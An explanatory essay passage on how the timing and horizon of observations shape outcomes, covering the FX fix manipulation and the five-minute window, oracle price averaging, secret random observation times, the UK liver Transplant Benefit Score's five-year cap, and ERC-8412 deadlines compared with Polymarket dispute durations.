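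Many funds asked their banks to trade at whatever rate the fix turned out to be. Suppose a fund orders €500 million this way. The bank buys the euros shortly before and during the window, at an average of $1.3000. If its own buying pushes the fix up to $1.3005, it sells the euros to the fund at that rate and makes $250,000 at the fund's expense.

A bank that tried this alone might lose money if a rival had a large order to sell. Traders at competing banks reduced this risk by telling each other about their clients' orders in private chat rooms, and sometimes by passing orders to one another so that a single trader could do most of the buying. In November 2014 British, American and Swiss regulators fined six banks more than $4 billion for misconduct in currency trading.

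The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, recommended a longer window in September 2014, and in February 2015 the window grew from one minute to five. The fix for a major currency is the median of rates sampled throughout the window, so in an otherwise steady market a manipulator must hold the price away from its normal level for more than half of it. That used to take about 30 seconds and now takes two and a half minutes, which costs more and gives other traders more time to respond. Banks can still know their clients' orders beforehand, so the Board also wanted them to charge openly for these trades and keep information about the trades from spreading.

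Lending protocols have the same choice between a quick reading and a robust one. If a protocol averages a token's price over 30 minutes, someone who doubles the price for one minute raises the reading by only about 3%. But if the price really halves, the average has fallen by only a quarter after 15 minutes, and until the average catches up, people can borrow too much against the token.

### Secret and random times

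Another defence is to keep the observation time secret until it has passed. An operator could pick a random minute from an eight-hour trading day, publish a cryptographic commitment to it in the morning and reveal it after the market closes. A manipulator who can afford to distort the price for five minutes would have about a 1% chance of covering the chosen minute.

The operator's staff would still know the time, and could trade on it or sell it. To prevent this, the operator can record and timestamp all the day's prices and let a public random draw pick the minute afterwards, so nobody knows it while the market is open. The blockchain network Polkadot used a similar method in its auctions. Bidding ran for several days, and a later random draw determined when each auction had ended, so bidders gained nothing by waiting until the last second.

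Observing a price at random times doesn't help against someone who can distort it all day, which is easier with a small cryptocurrency than with the euro. Even when nobody is cheating, the price may be unusual in a single randomly chosen minute.

A bigger problem with keeping the observation time secret is that some people need to know it. An index fund trades at the fix because its investors will compare its performance with an index that uses the same rates. If the time were secret, an honest fund could not be sure of trading at those rates. Secrecy therefore works better for inspections than for settlements. If a lender might check a borrower's collateral at any moment, the borrower has a reason to keep enough of it all the time.

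### How far ahead to look

Choosing an observation point also means deciding how far into the future to count outcomes. Since 2018, the UK has used a computer score, the Transplant Benefit Score, to offer livers from deceased donors to adults on the national waiting list. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim is to give each liver to the patient most likely to benefit. The score estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one, but counts only the next five years.

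Take a younger patient who would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and an older patient who would live 1 year without and 10 with.

| Years counted | Gain for younger patient | Gain for older patient | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Older |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | Older |
| 15 | 12 | 9 | Younger |
| No limit | 27 | 9 | Younger |

Something like this happens with the real score. In a model based on 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit, the median score was 1,317 days for people aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although their liver disease was equally severe. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same for both groups, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, because predictions are capped at five years. Nearly all of the gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.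 The cap may not be the only cause, since the predictions of survival without a transplant could be biased.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, argues that the five-year limit understates the benefit for younger people. It explains that the scheme's designers chose this limit because they lacked longer-term data. PSC, or primary sclerosing cholangitis, is a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. The score also gives no weight to quality of life, although patients describe years on the waiting list when they were too ill to work.

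The patient groups acknowledge that fewer people have died waiting since the scheme began. A longer horizon would move some livers from older patients to younger ones, so some of the older patients would die sooner. Better data can show how many years each choice would save, but not whether thirty years for one person should count for more than ten for another, or whether the next few years matter most for everybody.

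The score has changed only in smaller ways. Its models dated from 2014, and NHS Blood and Transplant planned to update their estimates regularly. PSC Support and the other patient groups report that the agency also adjusted the score after it had an unintended effect on patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. A formal review followed, and in a September 2025 response to a draft, PSC Support's *NLOS* welcomed recommendations for a score based on need, for an appeals process, and against using age as an unadjusted variable. That December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work to implement it would begin. The agency's public description of the scheme still refers to the Transplant Benefit Score.

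PSC Support also complains that the agency had left some previously agreed adjustments undone for more than five years. An operator that picks a short horizon because long-term data don't exist yet should set a date to reconsider that choice once the data exist.

### Deadlines that arrive too early

Some observation points are deadlines, which can pass before the evaluation is finished. In *ERC-8412*, the proposed standard for registering acceptance criteria, the buyer also sets an expiry date in advance. If the verifier hasn't reported by then, the contract can record the case as expired, and payment systems have to treat that as a failure to meet the criteria. A commenter pointed out that a verifier who allows appeals might still be hearing one when the date arrives.

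The commenter's evidence came from Polymarket, a prediction market that settles most questions through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer with a deposit, and it stands unless it is challenged within a set period, usually at least two hours. The first challenge normally reopens the question for a new proposal, and a second sends it to a vote of people who hold UMA's token. In 2026, according to the commenter, disputed markets took a median of 3.3 hours to resolve after the first challenge, but 88.5 hours if a second challenge led to a vote. Of 2,666 disputed markets, 323 were disputed at least twice.

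The commenter didn't say where these figures came from, but other research supports their rough size. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed Polymarket's disputes from blockchain records, with monthly figures up to November 2025. The median time from a second challenge to settlement was between 67 and 90 hours, depending on Polymarket's software version. After a first challenge, a new proposal typically arrived within 5 to 48 minutes. Adding a two-hour challenge period gives a total not far below 3.3 hours. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that a vote takes 48 to 96 hours. Nechepurenko's data cover an earlier period and measure escalated cases from the second challenge, so they can't confirm the commenter's exact numbers.

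A one-day deadline would usually work, because challenges are rare, but it would fail in most of the cases that reached a vote, where people disagree most. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 challenges among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) also finds disputes in under 1% of the markets settled through UMA. The deadline would also give the buyer a reason to cause delay. If the buyer keeps the money when a case expires, and the deposits cost less than the payment, the buyer can challenge a fair verdict until time runs out.

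The point from which a deadline is measured also matters. Newer versions of Polymarket's software request an answer when they create the market, often before the event has happened. In Nechepurenko's data, the median wait for a first proposal was between 49 and 207 hours, depending on the version. A three-day deadline measured from the request might pass before anyone could know the answer.

Evidence of an event can also appear after the deadline even if the event happened before it. The Defiant (2026) reports on a Polymarket contract, with more than $60 million in trading, on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed it on 1 June. Two people proposed resolving the contract as "No", others challenged them, and the question went to a vote. A contract like this needs one date by which the event must happen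 and a later one by which evidence of it must appear.

For *ERC-8412*, the commenter suggests either requiring an expiry date late enough to cover every possible appeal or adding a status for cases still under appeal when time runs out. The median is a poor guide to how late that date should be, since half of the escalated markets took longer than 88.5 hours. But with a very late expiry date, a seller whose verifier disappears has to wait a long time for the case to close. Pausing the clock during an appeal would keep the deadline short in ordinary cases, as long as the rules also limit the number of appeals.
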